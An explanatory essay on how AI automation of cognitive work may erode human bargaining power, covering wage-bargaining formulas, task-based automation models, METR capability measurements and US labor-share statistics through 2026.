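# Human bargaining power after AI surpasses most cognitive labor

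## What bargaining power is and why it may depend on work

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party because that party would be worse off without one's cooperation. For most adults it rests largely on work, because employers need staff and governments need workers' taxes and cooperation. If artificial intelligence (AI) can do the same work, employers and governments may need workers less. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued in *The Turing Trap* that people whom machines complement remain indispensable to production and so keep their bargaining power "in labor markets and in political decision-making", while those whom machines can replace lose it in both.

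Brynjolfsson calls these two uses of technology augmentation and automation. Jet engines augmented pilots because an hour of a pilot's work now carried passengers much further. Demand for flights grew, and so did the number of pilots. According to Brynjolfsson, augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries, and median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. Automation also makes an economy richer, and it could in principle share the gains widely, even with people whose work nobody needs any more. But those people would have little power to object if whoever controlled the technology later decided to share less. Brynjolfsson calls this the "Turing Trap", a situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

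The worry is about security as much as income. A $70 grant buys as much as a $70 wage, but someone living on the grant can't threaten to stop work, as a wage earner can, and needs some other threat.

### The wage bargain

Each side's bargaining power depends on what it would get if no deal were made, which economists call its outside option. For a worker, this might be another job, unemployment benefits or living on savings for a while. A nurse with offers from two other hospitals can turn down a poor offer and lose little, but she probably couldn't if she had rent due and no other offers.

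A simple formula ties the wage to the outside option:

w = b + β(p − b)

Here w is the wage, p is what the worker produces, and b is the worker's outside option. The surplus, p − b, is what the two sides gain by dealing with each other instead of parting, and β is the worker's share of it, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the worker produces 100, could get 40 elsewhere, and takes half the surplus. The surplus is 60, the worker's half is 30, and the wage is 40 + 30 = 70. The employer keeps the other 30. The part of the wage above the outside option, here 30, is the worker rent, which the worker loses if the talks fail.

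The formula above comes from a weighted version of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The two sides settle on the wage w that maximizes (w − b)^β × (p − w)^(1 − β), the product of their gains, each raised to the power of that side's bargaining strength. At the maximum, β(p − w) = (1 − β)(w − b), and solving for w gives the formula.

Changing one number at a time shows how technology can affect the wage. If a better tool raises p from 100 to 140, the wage rises from 70 to 90. This is augmentation. In Brynjolfsson's example, it is why an entrepreneur will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. If other employers stop hiring for the same occupation and b falls from 40 to 20, the wage falls to 60, although the worker is as productive as before. If β drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the wage falls to 55.

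The formula has two weaknesses. It takes β as given, and β covers much of what people ordinarily mean by bargaining power: how long each side can hold out, whether the workers negotiate together, and what the law allows. It also assumes that an employer who doesn't reach a deal with the worker gets nothing, which no longer holds once a machine can do the job.

### Pay, labor's share and the cost of a strike

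How much workers are paid doesn't reliably indicate how much leverage they have. For example, a hypothetical airport takes in $1,000,000 a day and spends $400,000 of that on wages and benefits. Sixty of its workers refuel the aircraft for $150 a day each, a total of $9,000, or less than 1% of the airport's income. If all sixty walk out, few planes can leave once their tanks are low, and within a day or so the airport loses nearly all the income it would have earned.

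This example involves three separate quantities. The wage is $150 a day. The labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is 40% for the airport as a whole (national figures depend on which income statisticians count). The withdrawal loss, the fraction of total output lost if a whole group stops working, is close to 100% for the refuelers. It measures the economic leverage of a group acting together, and neither the refuelers' pay nor their tiny share of the airport's income indicates its size.

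The refuelers' pay can stay low because the airport normally bargains with them one at a time. If one quits, the other fifty-nine cover the shifts until a replacement arrives. The airport loses only the contribution of one worker out of sixty, which is the relevant p in the wage formula. If all sixty left at once, the airport would lose far more than sixty times as much.

The quantities can also move in opposite directions over time. If an economy's total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labor share falls from 60% to 40%, total pay rises from 60 to 80. Neither change determines how much output a general strike would eliminate. A strike stops the economy if everything else still depends on some step that only people can do. If machines can take over that step, output falls by little more than the difference between what people and machines produce. At the extreme, a population living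 entirely on dividends or grants can have a good income and a withdrawal loss of zero.

A threat to withdraw work is also strongest when the other side runs short quickly and takes a long time to find a substitute. A one-hour walkout by the refuelers causes the airport a few delays, but a week-long one is ruinous. Over a year, the airport could train new staff or install automatic pumps, and the loss would shrink again.

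### From one worker to a whole population

The refuelers have little individual leverage and a great deal of collective leverage. A surgeon with a rare skill may have a lot of individual leverage but few colleagues whose joint absence would close the hospital. A large withdrawal loss is only a potential threat until people can act on it together, and organizing them can be hard. Every refueler benefits from a raise that a strike wins, including those who keep working and drawing their pay, so each has some reason to let the others take the risk. Unions, strike funds and laws against firing strikers exist partly to deal with this problem.

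People use economic leverage to get better terms from employers and customers, and political leverage to get rights, services or a say in decisions from governments. The most ambitious part of Brynjolfsson's claim is that the two go together, and the argument for it is based on who holds knowledge. Historically, most of the know-how that production requires has been in people's heads. Nobody can know more than a small fraction of what it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so firms had to rely on many people, and power was spread among them along with the knowledge. An owner cannot buy a worker's knowledge outright, because the worker takes it with them when they leave, but once a machine holds that knowledge, someone can own it, sell it and gather it in one place.

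Brynjolfsson connects this to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover every future situation, so when something unforeseen comes up, whoever controls an indispensable asset can decide what happens. A person whose knowledge is such an asset can therefore gain a say in decisions as well as higher pay.

The economic half of this argument is better supported than the political half. For the political half, Brynjolfsson offers a historical parallel in free trade. Economists had proposed that countries open their borders to trade and then compensate the workers and regions that lost out. As the winners gained power, they went back on the compensation. This supports the fear that promises to share gains do not last once the recipients have nothing to withhold. But Brynjolfsson adds that the resulting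 anger helped bring about a populist backlash and new tariffs. This suggests that people whose economic position had weakened still had political power, though they did not use it as economists had hoped.

People have other sources of bargaining power besides work. They can revolt or refuse orders, so a ruler who needs human soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to serve. They also pay taxes, and a government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to want its citizens employed and productive. Brynjolfsson illustrates the link between jobs and tax revenue with two imaginary ventures that each earn $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but it collects payroll and income taxes on wages only from the one with employees.

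People don't have to be useful to hold votes and legal rights, and a pensioner's ballot counts as much as an engineer's. But these rights depend on officials, courts and armed forces continuing to honor them, and much of the dispute is about whether they would do so if people had no other leverage. Ownership provides income without work. A large enough holding can also bring control over something other people need, such as land, a company or the computers that run AI. In the terms of incomplete contracts, such a holding could give people an indispensable asset in place of the knowledge that machines had taken over.

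### How far AI has come in cognitive work

How urgent this is depends on how much cognitive work AI can already do. By late 2026, it can do much of the work that people can clearly specify and then check, especially in software. It is weaker where success depends on judgment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers record how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks. They then run an AI model on the same tasks several times and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

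METR tracks AI models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Its original chart showed the horizons of leading models doubling every four months. GPT-5, an OpenAI model added to the chart in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis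 posted nine days later, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an experienced professional's full day of work. METR compares its human testers to new hires or outside contractors, who lack an experienced employee's background. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

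The tests of judgment in the November update support this. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

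Results from actual workplaces are similarly uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work at the research institute Epoch AI, including the two that lead the institute's capabilities index. None met the standard it sets for employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, however, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's finding that its agents completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

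People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. That work is indispensable for now, but it takes few people, so it may preserve the leverage of a few senior people and do little for everyone else. Jobs can also last longer than a list of AI's abilities suggests, because each one combines many tasks. In a 2018 analysis of 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock found none in which machine learning could do every task. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so that count is out of date, but an employer still has to cover the last few tasks before it can do without the worker.

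Automation of physical work lags behind that of cognitive work, so the airport's accountants may well lose their leverage before its refuelers do. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. In 2022 Brynjolfsson still listed comforting a baby, crossing a cluttered forest and picking the ripest blueberry among the tasks that were difficult or impossible for machines. METR's tasks are done on a computer and do not measure these skills, so the doubling every few months does not show when machines will be able to nurse, repair or refuel.

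## How automation changes wages and labor's share of income

When machines can do only some of a job's tasks, the worker's pay depends on how much cheaper the machines make those tasks and how much work is left for people. Economists study this with task-based models, which treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation as the shift of tasks from people to machines.

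*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes several effects of automation on workers. Consider a car insurer whose staff register claims, check them against the policy, estimate repair costs and argue with garages over the bill. The insurer buys software that registers and checks the claims. Staff lose those two tasks, which is the displacement effect, and a smaller share of each premium then goes to wages. But handling a claim now costs less. If the insurer lowers its premiums, people buy more insurance or spend the savings on something else, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks may also appear, such as reviewing the claims that the software rejected. If people do these better than machines, the new tasks bring work back to them, which is the reinstatement effect.

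Automation lowers labor's share of income when it takes over workers' tasks (displacement), and new tasks for workers raise it (reinstatement). From US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo infer that employment grew more slowly over three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. So new tasks have not reliably kept pace with automation, even when machines were much less capable than they are now. A general-purpose AI might also learn a new task as soon as people do, in which case the task would do little to help workers.

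Models of this kind usually assume that employers compete for workers and pay each one the value of what one more worker would add. They leave out worker rents, which the threat of automation can also reduce. They mainly describe the outside option in the wage bargain, because they predict what other employers would pay.

### A smaller share of a larger output

A simple version of the model shows when a falling labor share comes with lower pay and when it comes with higher pay. Suppose that all tasks are equally important and that the economy spends the same amount on each, however cheap it becomes. Total output is then

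Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

Y is output, K is the amount of capital (machines and software), L is the amount of labor, and I is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks, so each uses K/I. Labor is spread evenly over the other tasks, so each uses L/(1 − I). Total spending is divided equally among all tasks, so labor's share of income is 1 − I and the wage is (1 − I) × Y/L. The table sets L at 1.

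| Capital (K) | Automated fraction (I) | Output (Y) | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.41 | 60% | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4.50 | 40% | 1.80 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 8.57 | 60% | 5.14 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 17.93 | 40% | 7.17 |

When the automated fraction rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the labor share falls from 60% to 40%, whether capital (K) is 4 or 40. But the wage falls by about 12% if K is 4 and rises by about 39% if K is 40. Because labor's share shrinks by a third, output has to grow by half to keep the wage unchanged. Output grows by only 32% when K is 4, but by 109% when K is 40.

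The difference comes from how cheap machines are compared with people. When machines do 40% of the tasks, a unit of capital costs a sixth as much as a unit of labor if K is 4, and a sixtieth as much if K is 40. Employers in both economies save money by automating, so they will do it whether or not wages rise as a result. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers but makes production only slightly cheaper.

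The 12% fall also depends on capital staying the same. Automation nearly doubles the return on capital in the poorer economy, which gives investors a reason to build more machines. If they kept building until the return fell back to its old level, capital would grow from 4 to about 22. The wage would then be 5.01, well over double its starting level, although the labor share would still be 40%. So automation can lower wages for some years and raise them later, depending on how quickly investment follows.

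The withdrawal loss is 100% in all four rows of the table because output in this formula needs every task and machines can't do the remaining ones.

In the example, each amount of capital per worker has a labor share at which the wage is highest, about 58% with 4 units of capital and about 33% with 40. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a general version of this for any competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling capital and labor doubles output. The wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker. Lowering the share reduces the wage directly, but the automation behind it can raise output per worker. The labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise the average wage.

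Autor and Kausik estimate that the labor share is above that level in all twelve industrialized countries they examine. Using US data from 1954 to 2019, they find that a 1% fall in the labor share raises the average wage by about 2.4%, and they calculate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth over that period. In the other eleven countries, taken together, the labor share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

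The theorem is more convincing than these estimates. Autor and Kausik estimate the effect on wages using a formula that contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars or euros. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would change the estimated effect and might reverse its direction. The worked example avoids this problem only because it assumes that one unit of capital does as much of a task as one unit of labor, which can't be determined from national accounts.

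The result also assumes that the labor share falls because of technology or investment. Autor and Kausik point out that if firms are instead using market power to take a larger part of income, a falling share reduces wages directly, with no gain in output to offset this. Even where the average wage rises, some workers' wages can fall.

### How easily AI replaces labor

In the worked example, a task keeps the same share of total spending when it becomes cheaper. This is because the example sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, at 1. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case having more of one makes the other more valuable relative to it.

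*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models firms that combine labor with AI capital, then combine both with physical capital such as buildings and equipment. In this model, adding AI capital lowers the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI capital is above 1, and lowers the wage only if that elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital. With α at 0.33, the threshold for wages is about 3.03, so at elasticities between 1 and 3.03, more AI raises the wage but lowers the labor share.

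The threshold is higher because labor also gains from a larger total output. If AI is only a moderately good substitute for workers, that gain outweighs what they lose to it. If AI is a nearly perfect substitute, adding it is like adding more workers to the same buildings and equipment, so each worker contributes less. The more production relies on physical capital, the lower this threshold is.

Let σ be the elasticity, let ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and let s be AI's share of the combined earnings of labor and AI. For each 1% of extra AI capital, the wage changes by (1 − α − ρ)s percent and the labor share by −ρs percent. The term (1 − α)s is the productivity effect, and ρs is the displacement effect. Wabenga Yango sets σ at 2, which makes s about 21%. The table shows the approximate effect of 10% more AI capital at σ = 2 and at three other elasticities, with s and α unchanged.

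| Elasticity between labor and AI | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +1.4% | +1.4% | no change |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.4% | −1.0% |
| 4 | +1.4% | −0.2% | −1.5% |

The changes in the labor share are relative to its initial level. At an elasticity of 2, labor initially receives about 53% of output, and its share falls by roughly half a percentage point. The calculation holds physical capital and hours of work fixed, so it leaves out any investment that follows.

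It is unclear which row applies. Wabenga Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce and relies on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in general. Most of those lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3. If they applied to AI, most would mean that more AI raises the labor share. But they come from decades when capital was mostly buildings, vehicles and machines that needed operators, and an AI agent that completes a task alone is probably a much closer substitute for a person. The assumed elasticity of 2 allows for some of this difference, but it may be too low for work that AI can do from start to finish.

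The labor share can also fall when the elasticity is 1 or less, as it did in the worked example, where machines took over tasks that only people had done before. Wabenga Yango's thresholds instead apply to an economy that adds AI while the technology stays the same. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) models both cases. In the model, extending automation to more tasks always lowers the labor share. Making machines better at tasks they already do lowers it if tasks are substitutes and raises it if they are complements. So software that already translates documents could raise the labor share by getting cheaper, then lower it by starting to draft contracts. In the early stages of automation, when machines do few tasks, the loss from automating new tasks is larger than the gain from improving machines at existing ones.

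### Why the middle of the wage scale lost ground first

The average wage can rise while many people's wages fall. In recent decades, automation in the United States and other rich countries mostly hurt workers in the middle of the wage scale. Economists call this pattern wage polarization, meaning that pay or jobs grow at the top and bottom relative to the middle.

The usual explanation goes back to a 2003 study by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Computers follow explicit instructions, so they are suited to routine tasks such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and many workers who did those tasks earned mid-level wages. Cleaning a cluttered room and managing a company are both hard to reduce to rules. Autor later connected this difficulty to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

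Acemoglu and Loebbing add a second explanation, which is that employers have little reason to automate work that is already cheap. Suppose a cleaner earns $12 an hour, versus $15 for a machine to do the same work; a bookkeeper earns $25, versus $12 for a machine; and a surgeon earns $200, versus $900 for a machine. Only the bookkeeper is worth replacing. If machines then become half as expensive, the cleaner's work costs $7.50 an hour to automate, and the cleaner's job is at risk too.

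In this model, workers differ in skill, tasks differ in complexity, and more skilled workers have an advantage in more complex tasks. People keep the least complex task if the least skilled workers can do it at a lower cost than a machine. The cost of a worker or machine is its hourly price divided by how much of the task it completes in an hour. If a similar condition holds for the most complex task, machines take over a range of tasks in between.

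As capital gets cheaper, this band widens in both directions. Displaced workers look for work just above or just below it and compete with those already there, who may have to move in turn. The effect weakens with distance, so workers near the band lose the most relative to everyone else. The extra pay for being more skilled grows above the band and shrinks below it. When machines do few tasks, some wages fall outright because the productivity gain is still small. Wages fall however many tasks machines do for people whose strengths and weaknesses closely match those of the machines.

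Low pay protects the least skilled workers from automation only while machines are expensive. If workers at every skill level compare best with machines in complex tasks, machines will take over all the simple tasks once they are cheap enough. Until then, the lowest-paid can move to simpler work that has not been automated. After that, further automation pushes everyone toward more complex tasks, where the least skilled are at the greatest disadvantage. This widens pay gaps along the whole scale and hurts the lowest-paid most.

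Raising the lowest wages can lead employers to automate sooner. Acemoglu and Loebbing simulate raising the US minimum wage from an average of $10.35 an hour to $16.10. Wages at the bottom rise by up to 10%, but employers automate more simple tasks and total employment falls by about 10%. The model assumes that employers compete for workers. If they instead used market power to keep wages down, a higher minimum would probably eliminate fewer jobs. There is some historical support for the basic mechanism. When the United States ended the Bracero program, about half a million Mexican farmworkers lost access to American farms, and farmers replaced much of their labor with machinery.

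Acemoglu and Loebbing also find that automation always raises the average wage, but this follows from how they treat capital. In their model, firms can always get more machines at the same cost, and workers receive everything left after firms pay for the machines. The result is therefore weak evidence about wages in an economy where AI is scarce or a few companies control it.

### How much of wage inequality automation explains

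*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) provides the main evidence on wages. It finds that 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades come from the relative wage declines of groups that specialized in routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly.

They divide workers into demographic groups and score each group by how much of its work machines displaced. The score is high if many of the group's members did routine jobs in industries that automated rapidly, and low if they worked elsewhere or did other kinds of tasks. The model yields a simple equation that predicts a group's wage change from its score, and the equation fits the data well.

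This design compares groups with each other, so the 50% to 70% refers to relative wages. If automation raised everyone's pay by the same percentage, the comparison would not show it. Import competition and the decline of unions also affected many of the same workers. Because automation was not assigned to industries at random, a study of this kind can't fully separate its effects from theirs, even with statistical controls.

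Based on the same estimates, "polarization" seems a slightly misleading name for what happened, because top earners pulled away from everyone else while the lowest earners gained little on the middle. Acemoglu and Loebbing use the estimates to calibrate their own model and report that automation hurt wages most around the 30th percentile. Between 1980 and 2016, it lowered wages there by only about 2% relative to the 10th percentile, but raised wages at the 90th percentile by about 17% relative to the median.

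The effect on the level of wages is less certain. The 2022 estimates imply that automation had little effect on the median wage. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, which also includes the gains from better machines in tasks already automated, the median wage rises by about 35% over the same period. The actual rise was about 30%, but education, new tasks and other changes also contributed. Much of the disagreement about whether automation has been good for the typical worker therefore depends on whether cheaper and better machines count as automation.

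### Whether AI repeats the pattern

AI affects a different set of jobs than earlier software did. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of occupations' exposure to AI and found that well-paid occupations tend to be the most exposed. An occupation is exposed if AI could technically do or assist with many of its tasks. Exposure doesn't indicate whether employers will replace workers or pay more for those who can now do more.

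Acemoglu and Loebbing simulate AI as making machines better at tasks that weren't yet automated, with little change in those that were. They set the size of this improvement so that output rises as much as it would from another 79% fall in the cost of capital, matching the fall between 1980 and 2016. Low-paid workers do worse under AI than under the fall in capital costs, and the highest-paid do better. Cheaper capital helps workers partly by improving tasks that are already automated, and this version of AI does little of that. The most skilled workers keep their tasks and benefit from the larger output.

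This prediction depends on people at the top remaining much better than machines at the most complex tasks. That assumption was reasonable when machines were mostly industrial robots and office software, but it looks weaker now that automation is advancing faster in cognitive work than in physical work.

Acemoglu and Loebbing's model also allows for the opposite outcome. If even the most skilled workers perform best relative to machines in the simplest tasks, machines take over all tasks above a certain level of complexity once capital is cheap enough. Acemoglu and Loebbing call this high-skill automation but do not work through its effects on pay. By the logic of the other cases, the gap between high and low earners should narrow, because lawyers and analysts would have to compete for simpler work. If enough of them did, pay could become more equal without the low-paid being better off.

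The model is hard to apply to AI because it ranks every task on a single scale of complexity. Repairing a boiler in a cramped basement may rank below drafting a routine contract, but the contract is probably easier to automate. AI might therefore take over tasks at many points on the wage scale while people keep doing the tasks in between. The effect on a particular worker would depend less on current pay than on which tasks remained and how many other people could do them.

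AI can also change pay within an occupation. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a technology tends to raise wages when it handles the less expert parts of a job, because the specialist's remaining skills become more valuable. It tends to lower wages when it makes the expert parts easy, because more people can then do the job. In experiments with simple tasks, AI usually helped inexperienced workers most, though some of them only pasted in its answers. Results for complex tasks were mixed.

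Employment data up to September 2025 were also mixed. Demand for skills that AI could easily replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20% to 50% on online freelance platforms. US companies that adopted AI had cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1%. These data predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate AI's potential effect on jobs now. But the American figures already differ from the earlier pattern, because the workers being harmed include beginners in well-paid occupations, while their older colleagues may be earning more for a time.

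## The falling labor share and how much of it technology explains

American workers now receive a smaller share of the country's income than at any time since official records began. In the first quarter of 2026, labor received 53.7% of nonfarm business income (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because they count different kinds of pay and divide them by different totals.

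### What the figures count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026), defines labor's share of a sector as compensation divided by the value of the sector's output. The bureau's best-known series covers nonfarm business, which excludes farms, government, nonprofits and owner-occupied housing, and it includes an estimated wage for self-employed people. The 49.6% figure comes from the Commerce Department, which counts only employees' compensation and divides it by all income earned from production in the country.

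Self-employment complicates any measure of the labor share. If a plumber with her own van earns $90,000, part of that pays for her work and part is a return on the van and tools, but no record splits the two. A measure that counts only employees' pay as labor income includes none of her earnings, so the measured labor share would fall if she left a firm to work for herself, even if she did the same work for the same money.

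Housing and depreciation also affect the measured labor share. Suppose a country earns 100. Employees receive 50, the self-employed 10 and businesses 32, of which 16 goes to replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining 8 is the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes, which national accounts count as income. Statisticians treat 6 of the 10 earned by the self-employed as pay for work.

| What the measure does | Labor income | Total income | Labor share |
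|---|---|---|---|
| Counts employees only | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Adds the work of the self-employed | 56 | 100 | 56% |
| Also leaves out housing | 56 | 92 | 61% |
| Also subtracts depreciation | 56 | 76 | 74% |

These choices can affect the trend as well as the level. The think tank ITIF points out that US rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%. This difference lowered labor's share of gross domestic income without any employer gaining at a worker's expense.

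Depreciation may become more important as companies buy computers for AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that US net imports of large computers had reached an annual pace of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. If the machines last five years, their owners need about $90 billion a year to replace one year's imports. A gross measure counts that money as capital income, although it makes the owners no richer.

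### The American record

In the nonfarm business series, labor's share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960. It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to Scheid (2026). Most of the fall came between the late 1990s and the years just after the 2008 financial crisis. The share then held fairly steady for a decade and began falling again after the pandemic.

The latest figure in this series is 53.0%, for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947 according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had earlier announced 52.8% for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The bureau probably revised that figure upward later, so changes of a few tenths of a point between quarters mean little.

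The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) also shows employees' share falling, from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

Pay has still been rising. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation grew by 1.0% after inflation and output per hour by 2.1%. Labor's share is real hourly pay divided by output per hour, so this gap of 1.1% would lower it by a little over half a percentage point. (The calculation ignores differences between consumer prices and the prices that businesses receive.)

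Part of the recent fall may be ordinary business-cycle movement. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, compared it with earlier episodes. Before 2000, labor's share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and never really recovered. Its path after the pandemic looked more like the older pattern, leaving it 1.6 points below its earlier level, and the article found little evidence that this episode would end differently from past ones. But the rise late in the expansion hasn't come yet, and the share has reached new lows since the article was written.

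Evidence from other countries is mixed. The economist Brent Neiman reports that labor shares were well below their historical levels in most of the countries he and his coauthor examined, including Germany, Japan, China and India. But in the eleven other countries Autor and Kausik studied, the labor share rose slightly overall. Comparisons between rich and poor countries need to include the self-employed, because self-employment is much more common in poor countries. The International Labour Organization's estimates for 2004 to 2025, which appear in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), include them.

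### Automation, market power and worker power

Economists have proposed several causes for the decline, and a formula for a single firm shows why they are hard to tell apart:

labor share = θ / (μ × ν)

Here θ is the percentage by which output falls if the firm uses 1% less labor. The markup, μ, is the firm's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit, and ν is the revenue the last worker brings in divided by that worker's wage. With θ at 0.70, μ at 1.12 and ν at 1, labor's share is 62.5%, about the US average in the 1980s. It would drop to roughly 55%, about the average since 2020, if θ fell to 0.62, μ rose to 1.26, or ν rose to 1.13. It isn't possible to tell from the labor share alone which of these happened.

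Automation reduces θ because machines take over tasks that people used to do. If automation is the main cause of the decline in labor's share, the share should have fallen most where equipment prices fell most. Neiman found that this was generally true for computing and communications equipment.

Market power raises the markup, μ. A firm with few competitors can charge more and produce less, which raises profits but lowers output, whereas automation normally raises output. In *The Decline of the Labor Share*, Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022) used restrictions from a simple model to separate the causes and concluded that automation was the main one, although rising markups had played an important role over the previous 20 years. They also found that capital and labor are complements, so more capital may in itself have raised labor's share. Ann Harrison found that technology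 and globalization were both important between 1995 and 2019. Her results for market power, which she measured by how much of an industry its largest firms control, varied with a country's institutions.

Labor's share of income can also fall across an industry without changing at any firm. Suppose a small retailer pays 70% of its income to labor and a large, highly automated one pays 40%. If the small retailer has 80% of the market, labor's share of the industry is 64%. If each has half the market, it is 55%. David Autor and several colleagues argued in 2020 that "superstar" firms had lowered the national share in this way. Their argument depends on how much of the decline comes from business moving between firms rather than from changes inside them. The New York Fed economists found that movement between fourteen broad sectors explained almost none of the fall since the pandemic. That doesn't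 rule out the superstar explanation, because business moving from one retailer to another stays within the same sector.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that the labor share also fell because workers had become less able to claim part of their employers' profits. They estimated these worker rents from the extra pay that people earned in unionized workplaces, large firms and high-paying industries. By their estimate, the rents fell from about 12% of the net output of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. A loss of worker power would let unemployment fall further before pay and prices began to climb, whereas firms that had mainly gained power over customers should have restricted output and hired fewer people. The United States had both low unemployment and low inflation in the late 2010s, which fits a loss of worker power better.

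The main problem with attributing the decline to weaker worker power is that labor's share also fell in countries with strong unions or labor laws, such as Germany and Japan. A cause common to many countries, like cheaper computing, explains that more easily than American labor law does. But technology and worker power may not be separate causes. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021) argue in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* that technology, globalization and market concentration all reduce labor's share mainly by making job loss more costly for workers, which weakens their bargaining position.

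Employers' power over wages may depend on technology. Traina found that US manufacturing workers' pay, as a share of their marginal revenue product (the revenue the last worker adds), roughly halved between 1972 and 2014. The gap between pay and marginal revenue product was closely related to firms' use of information technology, and much less clearly related to how few employers local workers could choose from. Mengano also estimated a fall in workers' bargaining power, but attributed only a small part of it to technology, competition, trade and outsourcing.

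Even people who agree that weaker bargaining power is the problem disagree about its cause. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening*, blames policies that favored employers and thinks technology played little part. The Cato Institute, in *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers*, blames policies that discourage people from changing jobs.

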